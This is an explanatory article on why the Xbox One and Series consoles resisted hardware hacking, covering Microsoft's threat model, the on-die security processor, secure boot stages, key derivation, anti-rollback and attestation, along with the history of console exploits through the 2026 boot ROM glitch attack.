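# Why Xbox One and Xbox Series consoles resisted hardware hacking

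## What a locked console protects and how long the Xbox One held

The Xbox One is a home video game console that Microsoft released in November 2013. It is a fairly ordinary computer inside, except that it runs only software Microsoft has approved. Console makers have long imposed some version of this restriction, and owners have found ways round it. In his talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Tony Chen (2019), a Microsoft engineer who worked on the Xbox One's defences, claimed that every earlier console since the first Atari had ended up running pirated games. When he gave the talk, the Xbox One was almost six years old and nobody had publicly broken its security.

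The Xbox One was first hacked in July 2024, when the developers Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released Collateral Damage, an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) that took over only the part of the console that runs apps and menus. By mid-August Microsoft had patched the flaw and withdrawn the app that the exploit used, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024). In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen fully broke the console's security with a hardware attack on the first code it runs. No software update can fix the flaw, but the attack works only on the original 2013 model and not on the later One S or One X, as Pure Xbox reported.

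So the 2013 model held for a little over twelve years. That figure counts only public exploits, and someone may have found a working one earlier and kept it private. It also includes years well past the machine's commercial life, since Microsoft released the One S in 2016 and the Series X and Series S in 2020. Still, twelve years is a very long time for a device to hold when attackers have physical possession of it. Designers of AI chips with built-in limits on who may use them, or for what, face much the same problem.

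### Why console makers lock their machines

Console makers earn their money mostly from games. In 2021 the Microsoft vice president Lori Wright testified in the lawsuit between Epic Games and Apple over app store fees. "We sell the consoles at a loss," she said, according to GeekWire, and Video Games Chronicle reports her saying that Microsoft had never earned a profit on an Xbox. Apple disputed this so persistently that the judge began asking witnesses for proof, and Axios' *Gaming console losses are a hot topic at Epic v. Apple trial* (2021) notes that none of the three big console makers publishes a breakdown. A 2019 Microsoft analysis that came out at the trial estimated that Sony was losing 34% on hardware late in the PlayStation 4's life, while Nintendo's Switch business made a 6% profit. As a general rule, it is therefore safer to say that consoles sell near or below cost than that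 they sell at a loss.

In his conference slides *Keeping Secrets In Hardware*, Andrew Huang, who took the original Xbox apart while at MIT, estimated that Microsoft lost $100 to $200 on each console (Huang, 2002). Microsoft earned about $7 on a game from an outside publisher and three to four times as much on one of its own. If a buyer picks one Microsoft game for every two from other publishers, Microsoft earns an average of $12 to $14 a game and recovers its loss after 8 to 18 games. Huang's own round figure was about 20 games, or more than $1,000 of software at retail prices.

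These are an outsider's estimates from 2002, but they explain why Microsoft locked the console. An owner who copies games instead of buying them leaves Microsoft with the loss on the console and no income from games. Turning the console into a general-purpose PC has the same effect without any piracy, and Huang listed that as a threat too. Cheating is also a threat because a player running altered software can spoil online games that other people pay to play.

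To pay for itself, the lock only has to deter enough owners, for long enough, that most owners buy their games. Huang thought an economic or legal barrier could be sufficient.

### What happens when the console starts

The Xbox One's main processor, graphics processor and a small separate security processor all sit on a single piece of silicon, the system-on-chip or SoC. When someone presses the power button, the security processor starts first. It first runs the boot ROM, a short program that the factory builds into the silicon. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* gives its size as roughly 19 kilobytes of executable code. Neither the owner nor Microsoft can rewrite it, so any mistake in it stays for the life of the chip.

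The boot ROM's main job is to load the next program from the console's flash storage and start it. Because the owner can open the case and rewrite the flash, the boot ROM has to verify, before starting the program, that it came from Microsoft and that nobody has changed it since.

It does this with a digital signature. Microsoft holds a private key, which is a very large secret number, and the console holds a matching public key. When Microsoft finishes a program, it computes a hash, a short value that changes if even one bit of the program changes, and signs the hash with the private key. The console computes the hash again and uses the public key to check it against the signed one. The program runs if they match, and otherwise the start-up halts. Someone who reads the public key out of the console gains very little, because that key can check signatures but can't make them.

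Keys are also used for encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In symmetric encryption, a common kind, the same key scrambles and unscrambles the data. A console that uses it to read its own software must therefore contain the secret key, and anyone who extracts that key can encrypt data as well as decrypt it.

Once the second start-up program is running, it checks the signature on a third before handing over control, and each later stage does the same for the next. This process is called secure boot. Partway through, the console starts the hypervisor, a layer of software that runs beneath the operating systems and controls which memory and devices each of them can reach. The Xbox One has three operating systems. The Host OS manages the machine, the System OS runs apps and menus, and the Game OS runs games. If an attacker takes over the System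 OS, the hypervisor is supposed to confine the damage to it.

Software signatures don't normally expire, so an owner could reinstall last year's version even if researchers have since found a security hole in it. Chip designers guard against this with anti-rollback, which uses eFuses, bits on the chip that can be set once and never reset. An update sets another bit, and from then on the start-up code rejects any software whose version number is lower than the number of bits set.

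All of this assumes that the chip executes its instructions correctly. In a glitch attack, the attacker briefly disturbs the chip's power, clock or reset to make the chip skip or garble an instruction. If that instruction was the one that halts the console on a bad signature, start-up continues as if the signature were good.

It is difficult to know when to attack, but a side channel helps. The power a chip draws varies slightly with what it is doing, and so does the time it takes. Someone who records those differences can often work out roughly which stage of start-up the chip has reached, without reading its code.

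### Two earlier consoles that fell

The original Xbox, released in 2001, was vulnerable from the first step of its start-up. Microsoft had hidden the first 512 bytes of code, including a symmetric key, in a support chip rather than the main processor. Every time the console started, the code and key travelled unencrypted to the processor over a connection called a bus, protected only by the bus's speed. Huang's *Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (2002), an MIT memo that shares its title with the slides, describes how he read this traffic with cheap custom electronics and recovered the key, which was the same in every Xbox. The console checked its next program only by decrypting it and looking for a fixed number near the end, so anyone with the key could prepare a replacement that passed.

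Huang concluded from this that console designers should treat every bus as readable, check software with signatures so that the console needs no secret to verify it, and put the first code on the processor's own silicon. He also noted in his slides that this last step would still leave attacks through the chip's supply voltage, the kind Gaasedelen used 24 years later.

The Xbox 360 of 2005 was a much harder target. One researcher who eventually broke its hypervisor in software ranks it among the most secure code Microsoft has ever written. In *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2* on icode4.coffee, he counts only one earlier software bug, which he suspects the compiler caused. Attackers got in through the hardware instead. In the Reset Glitch Hack, a small add-on chip disturbed the processor's reset line while the start-up code was checking the next stage, so code that Microsoft had never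 signed passed the check. The attack worked even though the start-up code was correct, because the glitch stopped the processor from executing it correctly.

Microsoft evidently learned from the reset glitch. According to the account quoted in Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026), reset glitching was not possible on the Xbox One, which is why Gaasedelen turned to the voltage. Developers are still finding new ways to modify the Xbox 360. Rob (2026) reported in *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years* that a developer known as Grimdoomer released a persistent, software-only modification for it in October 2026.

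### What "hacked" can mean

People use the word to mean at least three things, and the Xbox One's record looks quite different depending on the meaning.

An owner may get unsigned code running in one compartment. The console starts normally and every signature check passes, but a flaw in a running program then lets the owner take over the operating system around it. The Collateral Damage exploit did this to the System OS on both the Xbox One and the Series consoles. One of its developers said it was not a jailbreak, meaning a general release from the manufacturer's restrictions. De Meo explains in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that the System OS is the same environment owners already control when they switch on Microsoft's official developer mode.

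Playing pirated games doesn't require unsigned code. Xbox 360 owners were playing copied discs by 2006, years before the Reset Glitch Hack, because they had altered the DVD drive to report the copies as originals. The console still ran only signed software. Conversely, running unsigned code in the System OS did not by itself let people play pirated games. Also in 2024, Xbox One Research published a method that used a flaw in one commercial game to copy other games off the console. It worked only on certain software versions, and the console still had to load a licence for each game, so copying a game's files was not enough to make a console run an unpaid copy.

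The next level is full control from boot. The attacker's code runs in place of the program that the boot ROM should have checked, so the attacker can remove every later check. Gaasedelen's attack reaches this level. It allows unsigned code in the hypervisor and the operating systems, and it opens the security processor, so an attacker can decrypt games and system software. According to the abstract of his talk, in Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), he targeted the boot ROM because it was the only critical code that Microsoft had not made disposable. With the other layers, breaking one version gives an attacker no way to decrypt or run later updates.

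The position in December 2026 was roughly this:

| Console | Unsigned code in one compartment | Pirated games | Full control from boot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Xbox | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Xbox 360 | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a stage after the boot ROM |
| Xbox One, 2013 model | Yes, 2024 (since patched) | No public case known | Yes, March 2026 |
| Xbox One S and One X | Yes, 2024 (since patched) | No public case known | No public attack known |
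| Xbox Series X and Series S | Yes, 2024 (since patched) | No public case known | No public attack known |

The piracy column is the least certain. After the March 2026 talk, Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked* listed pirated games only as something the attack could allow. Seven months later, *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) described PlayStation 5 owners pirating games by the thousand, but said only that the Xbox "isn't immune from future jailbreaks". A few people may well have pirated Xbox games without telling anyone. Nothing in the 2013 model now rules out piracy, but each owner would first have to make several hardware modifications and then carry out a glitch that Pure Xbox calls very difficult.

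## The threat model: the owner as attacker, with a limit on cost

A threat model is a designer's working assumption about who will attack a device, what they can do to it and how much they will spend. Microsoft settled the Xbox One's threat model before the console's 2013 launch, but outsiders learned the details only in October 2019, when Microsoft's Tony Chen presented it at the Platform Security Summit in Redmond. In *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1*, 3mdeb, a firmware company that attended, describes this as the first time the material was presented to an open audience. Chen also gave the talk at BlueHat Seattle, a Microsoft security conference. According to his Microsoft staff profile, *Tony Chen*, he began working on Xbox security in 2011, after a decade on the online service Xbox Live.

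### The owner as the attacker

Most computer security protects the owner from somebody else, such as a thief who takes a laptop or a stranger who sends a malicious file. PC designers have long accepted that this protection is much weaker once the attacker has the machine in hand. *Hardening with Hardware* (Weston, 2018), a set of Microsoft slides, repeats an old company maxim that a computer stops being yours when an attacker has unrestricted physical access to it. Weston wanted Windows to do better, but promised protection only against an attacker with "casual physical access".

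An Xbox owner has unrestricted physical access to the console from the day of purchase. The owner can open the case, replace parts, buy a second console for destructive tests, and work unobserved for years. Modchips (small add-on chips that defeat the protection) also don't have to be installed by deception, because an owner who wants free games will willingly fit one or pay a shop to do it.

### What the designers trusted

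Chen's team trusted only the SoC die, the silicon itself without the contacts and circuit board around it. AMD and Microsoft used a 28-nanometre process for it, and according to 3mdeb, nobody could economically modify circuits that small. According to the notes for an episode of the podcast Firewalls Don't Stop Dragons with Chen, attackers can read keys off the wires of a PC motherboard, but the wires inside a processor are microscopic and surrounded by plastic.

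Everything else in the box was untrusted, because the owner could disconnect a part and attach something that imitated it. The untrusted parts included the hard disk and optical drive, which were ordinary separate units, and the 16 memory chips surrounding the processor on the main board (TechInsights teardown, 2013).

An owner can rewrite the flash storage, and signatures alone don't stop them from going back to old code. In *Breaking the console*, Prado describes an early Xbox 360 attack that loaded the flash with an old version of the system containing a known flaw, then reached the flaw through a debugging connection Microsoft had left open. The anti-rollback record therefore has to be on the die, not in the flash.

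An owner can also take out the hard disk and edit it on a PC. Even files that contain no programs are dangerous. Several games for the original Xbox loaded saved games without checking their length, so an overlong file could overwrite neighbouring memory and run the owner's code. Prado explains that games on that console ran with full privileges, so a flaw in one game was enough to give the owner control of the whole machine.

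The optical drive is a problem because earlier consoles relied on it to detect whether a disc was genuine. Modchips for the first PlayStation imitated the drive's "genuine disc" signal, and the processor then ran whatever was on the disc. If the drive's signal can be faked, the console has to check the game itself.

Chen listed memory with the flash and the hard drive as a source of data that the console could not trust, though the reason is less obvious for memory. A program that has passed its signature check sits in memory while it runs, and the data travels between the memory chips and the SoC over connections that an owner can reach. With the right equipment, the owner could read the program there or change it after the check, so a valid signature at loading time does not guarantee what the processor executes later.

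Finally, the designers assumed that an attacker would get at every pin, the metal contacts through which the SoC exchanges data and receives its power, clock and reset signals. Some makers of unlicensed cartridges for the Nintendo Entertainment System had used a voltage spike to disable the console's lockout chip decades before the reset glitch on the Xbox 360. The pins are a hard part of the trust boundary to protect because the die needs outside power to work. An owner who can't alter the circuits can still disturb them through the pins, as the 2026 attack did.

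With the boundary at the die, Microsoft had to make sure that owners gained nothing by tampering with the circuit board, but it didn't have to stop them from tampering. *SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024), a review of attacks on circuit boards, gives some support for this approach. It criticizes researchers for citing console modchips as a reason to build tamper detection into boards, when the root causes of those hacks were implementation errors and poor security architecture. According to Xbox One Research's *Platform Security processor (AMD PSP)*, the Xbox One's keys are also inside the boundary, where only code on the security processor can use them.

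### The ten-game limit

No consumer device can withstand an attacker with unlimited money, so Microsoft only required that modifying a console cost the user more than the price of ten games, or about $600. The figure comes from 3mdeb, in one attendee's summary of a talk, so it may not be exact.

A pirate saves the price of the games, so an owner who would otherwise have bought ten games at $60 each gains nothing by spending $600 on a modification. The limit is based on the owner's savings, which are much larger than Microsoft's loss. On Huang's estimates for the original Xbox, ten pirated games would have cost Microsoft less than $300. The limit doesn't deter everyone, since someone who would have bought forty games could spend $600 on a modification and still save $1,800.

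The cost limit put attacks on the silicon out of scope. Semiconductor manufacturers have tools that can expose a chip's circuits, probe them, and cut or rewire them. Some of these methods will defeat almost any defence, but Microsoft assumed an owner wouldn't spend thousands of dollars on such tools.

3mdeb reports that Chen described a group who bought several Xboxes, stripped the chip layer by layer to learn its design, and worked out where to drill to destroy the parts that enforced security. The group reportedly succeeded, but nobody released a public exploit for almost five years after the talk. That is consistent with the cost limit, because an attack that requires laboratory work on each console is useless to ordinary owners.

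### Why a break that can be copied matters more

The $600 limit is not enough on its own, because the cost of a laboratory attack protects other consoles only if attackers have to pay it again for each one. If the group had extracted a secret that unlocked every Xbox One, they could have paid once and posted the result online.

Microsoft engineers had worked through this problem in the early 2000s. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, Biddle, England and colleagues assumed that somebody would break at least one copy of any protection system. They were mainly concerned with whether the knowledge gained from one copy would also break the rest. They called a system with this weakness "break-once, break everywhere", and their main example was DVD encryption. The code that defeated it spread through websites and newsgroups and appeared on T-shirts.

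The PlayStation 3 had the same weakness. Its signature scheme needed a fresh random number for each signature, but Sony used the same number every time, which let researchers calculate its private signing key. George Hotz then published the key, as Prado recounts, and anyone could use it to sign software that consoles trusting that key would accept. The Xbox 360's reset glitch also worked on a great many consoles, but someone had to open each one and install a chip.

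Consoles do have an advantage over DVDs here. Biddle and colleagues point out that file sharing depends on people having devices that will play the copies. A copied song plays on any computer, but a copied Xbox game needs a console that will accept it, or an emulator (a program that imitates the console on a PC). Someone who breaks one console can leak games from it, but other owners can't play them on their own consoles unless those are broken too.

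### When an attack pays

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, treats online crime as a business. An attack must, on average, earn more than it costs, and it becomes a lasting problem only when attackers can spread their one-off costs over many targets.

The same reasoning works for consoles. Let F be the one-off cost of finding an attack, c the cost of applying it to each console, v its value per console and N the number of consoles. Applying the attack to N consoles is worth Nv and costs F + Nc, so it pays when

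N(v − c) > F

Here is an example with invented figures, apart from the $600. Suppose that an attack costs F = $250,000 to find and c = $100 to apply, and that it saves each owner v = $600, the price of ten games. Each console then contributes $500, and the attack breaks even at 500 consoles. That is a tiny number for a product that sells in the millions. With F and v held fixed, the break-even point moves with c as follows:

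| Cost per console (c) | Gain per console (v − c) | Consoles needed to cover F |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $600 | 417 |
| $100 | $500 | 500 |
| $500 | $100 | 2,500 |
| $590 | $10 | 25,000 |
| $600 or more | None | No number is enough |

Making the attack harder to find helps much less. If F doubles to $500,000, the break-even point only doubles, to 1,000 consoles. To make the attack unprofitable across a million willing owners at c = $100, Microsoft would have to push F up to $500 million. Pushing c above $600 does the job at any N, which is presumably why Microsoft set its limit per console. (The threshold would be far higher for a governed AI accelerator, because v would be.)

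The top two rows of the table look almost the same, but a free, copyable break is more dangerous than they suggest because more owners would use it. Many people who would never open their console will download a file. Herley's earlier paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* makes this point about attacks on internet users. Attacks whose cost barely depends on the number of users reach orders of magnitude more people than attacks that take effort for each user.

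Modchip sellers can reach console owners more easily than Herley's criminals can reach their victims. Herley counts physical attacks among those that don't scale, because getting close to a million people costs far more than getting close to one, and he thinks criminals struggle to work out which targets are worth the effort. Modchip sellers avoid both problems because owners already have physical access to their consoles, and those who want the attack come forward.

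### How separate keys raise the cost

If all consoles share a key, as original Xbox consoles did, the work of extracting it counts toward F, because one person can do it once for everyone. If each console has its own key, an attacker who needs the key has to extract it from every console, so the work counts toward c. Suppose that extraction takes $1,000 of laboratory time per console, another invented figure. Then c in the example rises from $100 to $1,100, and the attack is unprofitable however many customers there are. Biddle and colleagues saw the same pattern in pay television, where a broadcaster's exposure to piracy is proportional to the number of customers who share a key.

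Separate keys don't protect against an attack that bypasses the check without the key, or one that reads the key out of each console for a few dollars. Some shared keys are also still needed, because every console must read the same game discs. 3mdeb mentions a global key on the Xbox One that only the boot ROM stage could reach.

A console maker can also lower v by blocking an exploit with an update, which shortens the time an owner benefits from it, or by cutting off online play. A PlayStation 4 owner who jailbreaks the console loses access to Sony's online network, and Prado thinks that for people who value online play, this loss outweighs anything they gain from unsigned software.

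### Attackers who don't want money

The inequality treats gains and costs as if they all fell to one person. In practice, the person who finds the attack pays F, while most of v goes to the owners. A seller who keeps $50 from each modchip must sell 5,000 of them to recover $250,000, ten times the number in the example, and must do so before rivals copy the chip. Attackers who want to make a profit are therefore less likely to succeed than the inequality suggests.

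This reasoning hardly applies to people who want reputation or knowledge. Herley restricts his argument to financially motivated attackers for this reason, noting that others have often succeeded as soon as they get in. Console hacking has always attracted such people. Huang told the podcast Darknet Diaries that he wanted to share his Xbox work publicly, and the researcher behind icode4.coffee called the Xbox 360's hypervisor "the final boss". Microsoft may have attracted more of them with the original Xbox. According to Steil's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*, Microsoft used a single security system to keep out Linux, unlicensed software and copied games, so Linux enthusiasts had to defeat the same system as the pirates. For someone with these motives, success on one console can be enough, and F consists largely of spare time that they may enjoy spending.

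This matters for piracy because once such a person publishes an attack, nobody else has to incur F, and each owner only has to compare v with c. Gaasedelen couldn't observe what was happening inside the Xbox One's chip, so he had to develop new tools to do so, according to Schneier on Security. He then presented his results at a conference. Most of the 2013 model's remaining protection against other owners is c.

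## The security processor, its keys and the boot sequence

Microsoft trusted nothing outside the SoC die, so the security processor, which controls what code may run, had to be on the die. It is a small computer with its own core, memory and encryption hardware. It starts before the main processor's eight cores, which can't run anything until it releases them.

### A processor inside the main chip

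The security processor is on the same die as the main processor. When Microsoft announced its Pluton security processor for Windows PCs in November 2020, it wrote that the design first appeared in the Xbox One, in partnership with AMD, and went "directly into the CPU silicon". The hobbyists of Xbox One Research also place the security processor on the main die. Some accounts, including 3mdeb's summary of Chen's talk, mistakenly describe it as a separate chip.

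The console does have a second large chip, the south bridge, which may explain the confusion. It connects the SoC to slower parts such as the USB ports, the disks and the flash storage, according to SemiAccurate's *A deep dive into Microsoft's XBox One's architecture* (2013), a report on a talk Microsoft gave at a chip conference. The boot ROM is in the SoC, according to Gaasedelen's abstract in Thinkst, although SemiAccurate thought it was in the south bridge. Because the south bridge handles the flash, every stage of start-up after the boot ROM reaches the SoC from outside, over connections that an owner can tamper with.

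The security processor is inside the SoC, so no external bus connects it to the main processor for attackers to tap. A separate security chip would have brought back the weakness that Huang found in the original Xbox. In 2020 most PCs kept their keys in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip that a bus connects to the processor. Microsoft wrote that attackers with physical access had begun to steal or alter the data on that bus.

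The Xbox One has a version of the Platform Security Processor, a small ARM-designed core that AMD puts in its own chips. Xbox One Research inferred that the console's version runs Microsoft's code instead of the software AMD specifies. Tom's Hardware identifies the core as a Cortex-A5, while The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, a blog's account of the 2026 talk, identifies it as a Cortex-R4. The R4 seems more likely, because Gaasedelen had to get past a memory protection unit, which the R4 offers and the A5 doesn't.

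The core works with two encryption engines, which The CyberSec Guru calls the cryptographic co-processor and the streaming crypto processor. The second is presumably the "streaming crypto support" that Weston listed as a feature of the custom SoC, meant for decrypting large amounts of data quickly.

Dedicated engines also make it possible to use a key without exposing it to software. A program can have the engine decrypt data with the key in a particular keyslot, and it receives only the decrypted data. According to Xbox One Research, the Host OS has to send its requests to the security processor through a driver. The group's *FAQ* says some keys for games and apps may still end up in the memory of the Host OS and System OS. Microsoft claims that the Windows version of Pluton hides keys even from its own firmware, but this may not hold for the 2013 console.

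### From the power button to the Host OS

Most public detail about the individual stages comes from outsiders. *Bootloaders*, a page by Emily and tuxuser on the Xbox One Research wiki, lists three stages on the security processor (0SP, 1SP and 2SP), followed by a second bootloader called 2BL and a last stage that starts the Host OS. Gaasedelen's attack supports this list because, according to The CyberSec Guru, he used it to decrypt 1SP, 2SP, 2BL and the streaming engine's firmware.

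When the owner presses the power button, the main processor stays in reset and executes nothing, while the security processor runs the boot ROM, 0SP. Very little of the machine works yet, so the boot ROM copies 1SP from the flash into a small memory inside the SoC, out of reach of anyone probing the circuit board. The boot ROM then decrypts 1SP and checks its signature.

Semiconductor Engineering reports that the boot ROM checks two signatures, one RSA and one elliptic-curve, which rest on different mathematical problems. This is presumably because nobody can ever replace the boot ROM, so if it relied on only one kind of signature, a mathematical advance against that kind would leave every console permanently vulnerable. The boot ROM also records a hash of 1SP in a special register, then hands over control.

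1SP is the first code that Microsoft can replace with an update. 1SP and 2SP come from the same file on the flash, and both run on the security processor. 1SP prepares 2SP in the same way, by decrypting it, checking it and recording its hash. Emily and tuxuser report that the security processor's stages also read the eFuses and verify the console's certificates, but they don't say which stage does which task. The certificates are signed files that identify the individual console and specify what it may do.

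According to The CyberSec Guru, the security processor decrypts the later code, places it in the main processor's memory and only then releases the main processor from reset. Emily and tuxuser say 2BL starts once the security processor has finished its own boot, so 2BL is probably the first code the main processor runs. The security processor has already decrypted, checked and measured 2BL by then, so the main processor never has a chance to run unchecked code.

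2BL sets up the rest of the hardware and loads the final stage, which Emily and tuxuser call the Host VBI. This stage initialises the critical parts of the operating system and starts the Host OS. The streaming engine receives its firmware between these two stages, though Emily and tuxuser are unsure exactly when. According to 3mdeb, the console checks the integrity of the operating system as it loads. The Host OS can then start the virtual machines for apps and games.

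### Recording what ran

A signature check happens at a single moment, and a well-timed glitch can make it accept code it should reject. The hash registers provide a second defence. 3mdeb calls them platform configuration registers (PCRs), after the registers in a TPM, and reports that the Xbox One's custom versions store a hash for every boot stage. Recording a hash this way is called measuring the code.

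SCRT's *A Deep Dive into TPM-based BitLocker Drive Encryption* (2023) explains how the TPM kind works. Software can read a PCR freely, but the only way to write to it is an operation called extend. Extending combines the old value with the new measurement and hashes the result:

new value = H(old value, hash of the next stage)

Here H is the hash function. If an owner manages to run an altered 2SP, its hash is already in the register when it starts, and the altered code can't remove it. The code can extend the register again, but that only produces another wrong value. To get the right value, the owner would have to restart the console and load the genuine stages. The Xbox One's registers may differ from a TPM's in detail, but they would be useless if running code could remove an earlier hash.

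A register becomes a defence only when something depends on its value. On the Xbox One, the console's keys and access to Xbox Live depend on it.

### Shared keys and keys for one console

Microsoft sends the same start-up code to every console, so every console must be able to obtain the key that decrypts it. 3mdeb reports that this global key protects the first boot stage, stored in flash, and is also involved in decrypting games. Only the boot ROM can access the key, so a flaw in any later stage doesn't expose it.

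An attacker who obtained the global key could read Microsoft's start-up code and search it for bugs, but couldn't sign new software.

Keys unique to each console require more work from an attacker and let a server tell consoles apart. Public evidence of such keys on the Xbox One is limited and comes mostly from hobbyists. Xbox One Research reports that the chip stores its keys in eFuses, which the factory can set differently on each chip, and that each console has its own signed certificate. It is less clear which secrets differ between consoles and what each of them protects.

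The certificates for development consoles are better documented. Microsoft lifts some restrictions for game studios and its own engineers through a signed file on the console's flash, called a capability certificate. Xbox One Research's *Devkits* describes several levels. The most common one allows people to develop apps and expires every week. Others let a console ignore requests to set eFuses, and one near the top level lets it run custom versions of 1SP and 2BL.

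These certificates are a deliberate way around secure boot, but a leaked one won't work on another console. Each certificate contains the identity number of one SoC, and the signature covers that number. Another console's security processor will reject the certificate because the number doesn't match, and editing the number invalidates the signature.

A console that starts in developer mode loads a developer keyslot instead of the retail one, so it can't decrypt retail games or system software. Xbox One Research knows of two sets of developer keys, one of which is no longer in use, and suspects that Microsoft replaced that set after a series of leaks.

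### How later keys depend on earlier code

The global key is the first in a sequence of keys. 3mdeb reports that each key is available at the stage that needs it and then disappears, and Gaasedelen's abstract describes the software layers as bound to a "morphing key tree". Neither gives the formula for deriving the keys. Microsoft's patents show how such a scheme can work, but they describe general designs, not the Xbox One specifically.

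*Systems and methods for securely booting a computer with a trusted processing module* (England, Humphries and colleagues, 2006) proposed that a PC's TPM should release the secret needed to decrypt a piece of start-up code only when a register holds the expected hash. *Keying infrastructure* (England, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) described a sequence of keys that the device computes with one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. In one claim, each key depends on the previous key and on a hash of the code loaded at that point in the boot. Paul England, an inventor on both patents, also co-wrote the darknet paper. 3mdeb thought the Xbox One's method was very similar to RIoT, a Microsoft architecture for small connected devices that also derives its secrets from the code it loads.

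Call the boot ROM stage one, 1SP stage two and 2SP stage three. If K2 is the key that decrypts stage two, the key for stage three is

K3 = F(K2, H(stage two))

where F is the one-way function. The boot ROM would then proceed in this order:

1. Decrypt stage two with K2 and check its signature.
2. Compute the hash of stage two.
3. Compute K3 from K2 and the hash.
4. Make K2 unavailable until the next restart.
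5. Start stage two, which uses K3 to decrypt stage three.

The fourth step has to come before the fifth. If K2 were still available when stage two started, an altered stage two could hash a copy of the genuine stage two and compute the correct K3.

In a toy example, every value is between 0 and 99, and all sums keep only their last two digits. Stage two is three bytes, 12, 7 and 30. Its hash is the first byte, plus twice the second, plus three times the third, which gives 116, or 16. K2 is 46. To get K3, the console adds 7 times K2 to 3 times the hash, which gives 322 + 48 = 370, or 70.

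Stage three is 20, 63, 5. Microsoft knows K2 and the genuine stage two, so it can calculate K3, which is 70, in advance and encrypt stage three by adding K3 to each byte. The flash then holds 90, 33, 75, and the console subtracts K3 to recover the original. Suppose an owner changes the middle byte of stage two from 7 to 8.

| | Genuine stage two | One byte changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stage two | 12, 7, 30 | 12, 8, 30 |
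| Hash of stage two | 16 | 18 |
| K3 | 70 | 76 |
| Encrypted stage three on the flash | 90, 33, 75 | 90, 33, 75 |
| Stage three after decryption | 20, 63, 5 | 14, 57, 99 |

The owner hasn't touched stage three, but it now decrypts to garbage. An owner could keep the toy hash at 16 by raising the first byte by two and lowering the second by one. But with a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a second program with the same hash, and changing one byte produces an unrelated key.

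Normally, the altered stage two would fail its signature check and the console would halt. The key derivation matters if a glitch gets the altered code past that check. The code would still run, and the owner could even replace Microsoft's stage three with a homemade one. But the console would lack the keys for Microsoft's operating systems and for any game whose keys depend on them, so it would be a computer that can't play Xbox games. This is a much better defence against pirates than against people who only want to run Linux.

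The scheme also limits how long a successful attack stays useful. Someone who exploits a bug in the genuine stage two can learn K3, but not K2, which is no longer available when stage two starts. When Microsoft releases an update that repairs stage two, its hash changes, so does K3, and the attacker can't compute the new key. This would explain the statement in Gaasedelen's abstract that breaking one version doesn't help an attacker decrypt the next.

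It gives no protection if the boot ROM fails. Gaasedelen's attack took control before the console had derived any later keys, according to Semiconductor Engineering, so K2 and everything after it were accessible.

### Repairing a flaw in a later stage

In 2020 Microsoft listed recovery from software bugs among the benefits of the Xbox One's on-die design. According to The CyberSec Guru, Chen made the stronger claim that a bug in the boot ROM was the only software mistake Microsoft couldn't recover from.

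Suppose a researcher finds a serious flaw in 2BL. Microsoft fixes it in an update, and each console that installs the update sets an eFuse. If an owner then writes the old 2BL back to the flash, the security processor enforces the anti-rollback rule and will not start it. The same method works for 1SP because the boot ROM can also read the eFuses.

The Xbox 360 also had anti-rollback eFuses, but some owners bypassed them. According to Free60, a wiki about that console, Microsoft originally meant to set an eFuse only when an update fixed a critical flaw, but later set one with every update. At start-up, the console compared its eFuses with a counter in the flash and halted if they didn't match. The section of flash holding the counter was encrypted but not signed. An owner who had already extracted that console's own key could decrypt the section, edit the counter to match the eFuses and run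 an older system.

To close that gap, the signature has to cover the version number as well as the code. Changing the number would then invalidate the signature, whichever encryption keys the owner has. The Xbox One's boot stages are signed, so its version numbers are probably protected this way, though the public accounts aren't that detailed.

Anti-rollback works only after the console has installed the update. An owner can unplug the network cable and stay on the flawed version indefinitely. Someone who already controls the console can also block the update or stop it from setting the eFuse. Microsoft therefore needs to give people a reason to update, which Xbox Live provides.

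A server can use attestation to decide whether to let a device in. In the usual form, the server sends the device a fresh random number. The device's security processor signs that number together with the contents of its measurement registers, using a key that only this device holds. The server then checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of approved software. Because the number is different every time, an owner can't record a valid answer and reuse it later.

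Microsoft's exact protocol isn't public, and the clearest description of its role comes from a forum comment. In crtasm's *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, a March 2026 discussion on Hacker News, Mike Hearn wrote that the console proves to Xbox Live that it is genuine and in a secure state. He thought bugs in code that runs after the boot ROM hardly matter, because Microsoft can release an update and check remotely that the console has applied it. Hearn was summarising Gaasedelen's talk and doesn't speak for Microsoft.

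Xbox One Research gives an example that fits his description. People had an exploit for Edge, the console's web browser, and wondered why nothing came of it. The group explained that Edge can use the internet, or even the owner's home network, only while the console has a valid connection to Xbox Live. That connection requires the latest mandatory update, so an owner couldn't keep an old, vulnerable version offline and exploit its browser.

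Attestation doesn't stop an owner from exploiting a flaw offline, but it makes the exploit less valuable. An owner who keeps the old version can still run unsigned code but loses online play and probably new games too, since, according to Gaasedelen's abstract, breaking one version doesn't let an attacker run future content. This lowers v in the earlier inequality, though perhaps not by much for someone who only wants to play old games alone.

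All of this depends on the boot ROM measuring the next stage correctly. An attacker who controls the boot ROM can record the hash of Microsoft's 1SP in the register and then run something else, and every later answer to the server will look correct. Hearn accepted that Xbox Live couldn't detect such changes from the measurements, but said it could still recognise the console as a 2013 model. Microsoft could therefore apply extra checks to those consoles or, as a last resort, exclude them all, which would also shut out the many owners who have never opened theirs. Hearn expected anyone who took a modified console online to have to keep catching up with Microsoft.

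## Encrypted storage and memory, separate operating systems, and the 2024 exploit

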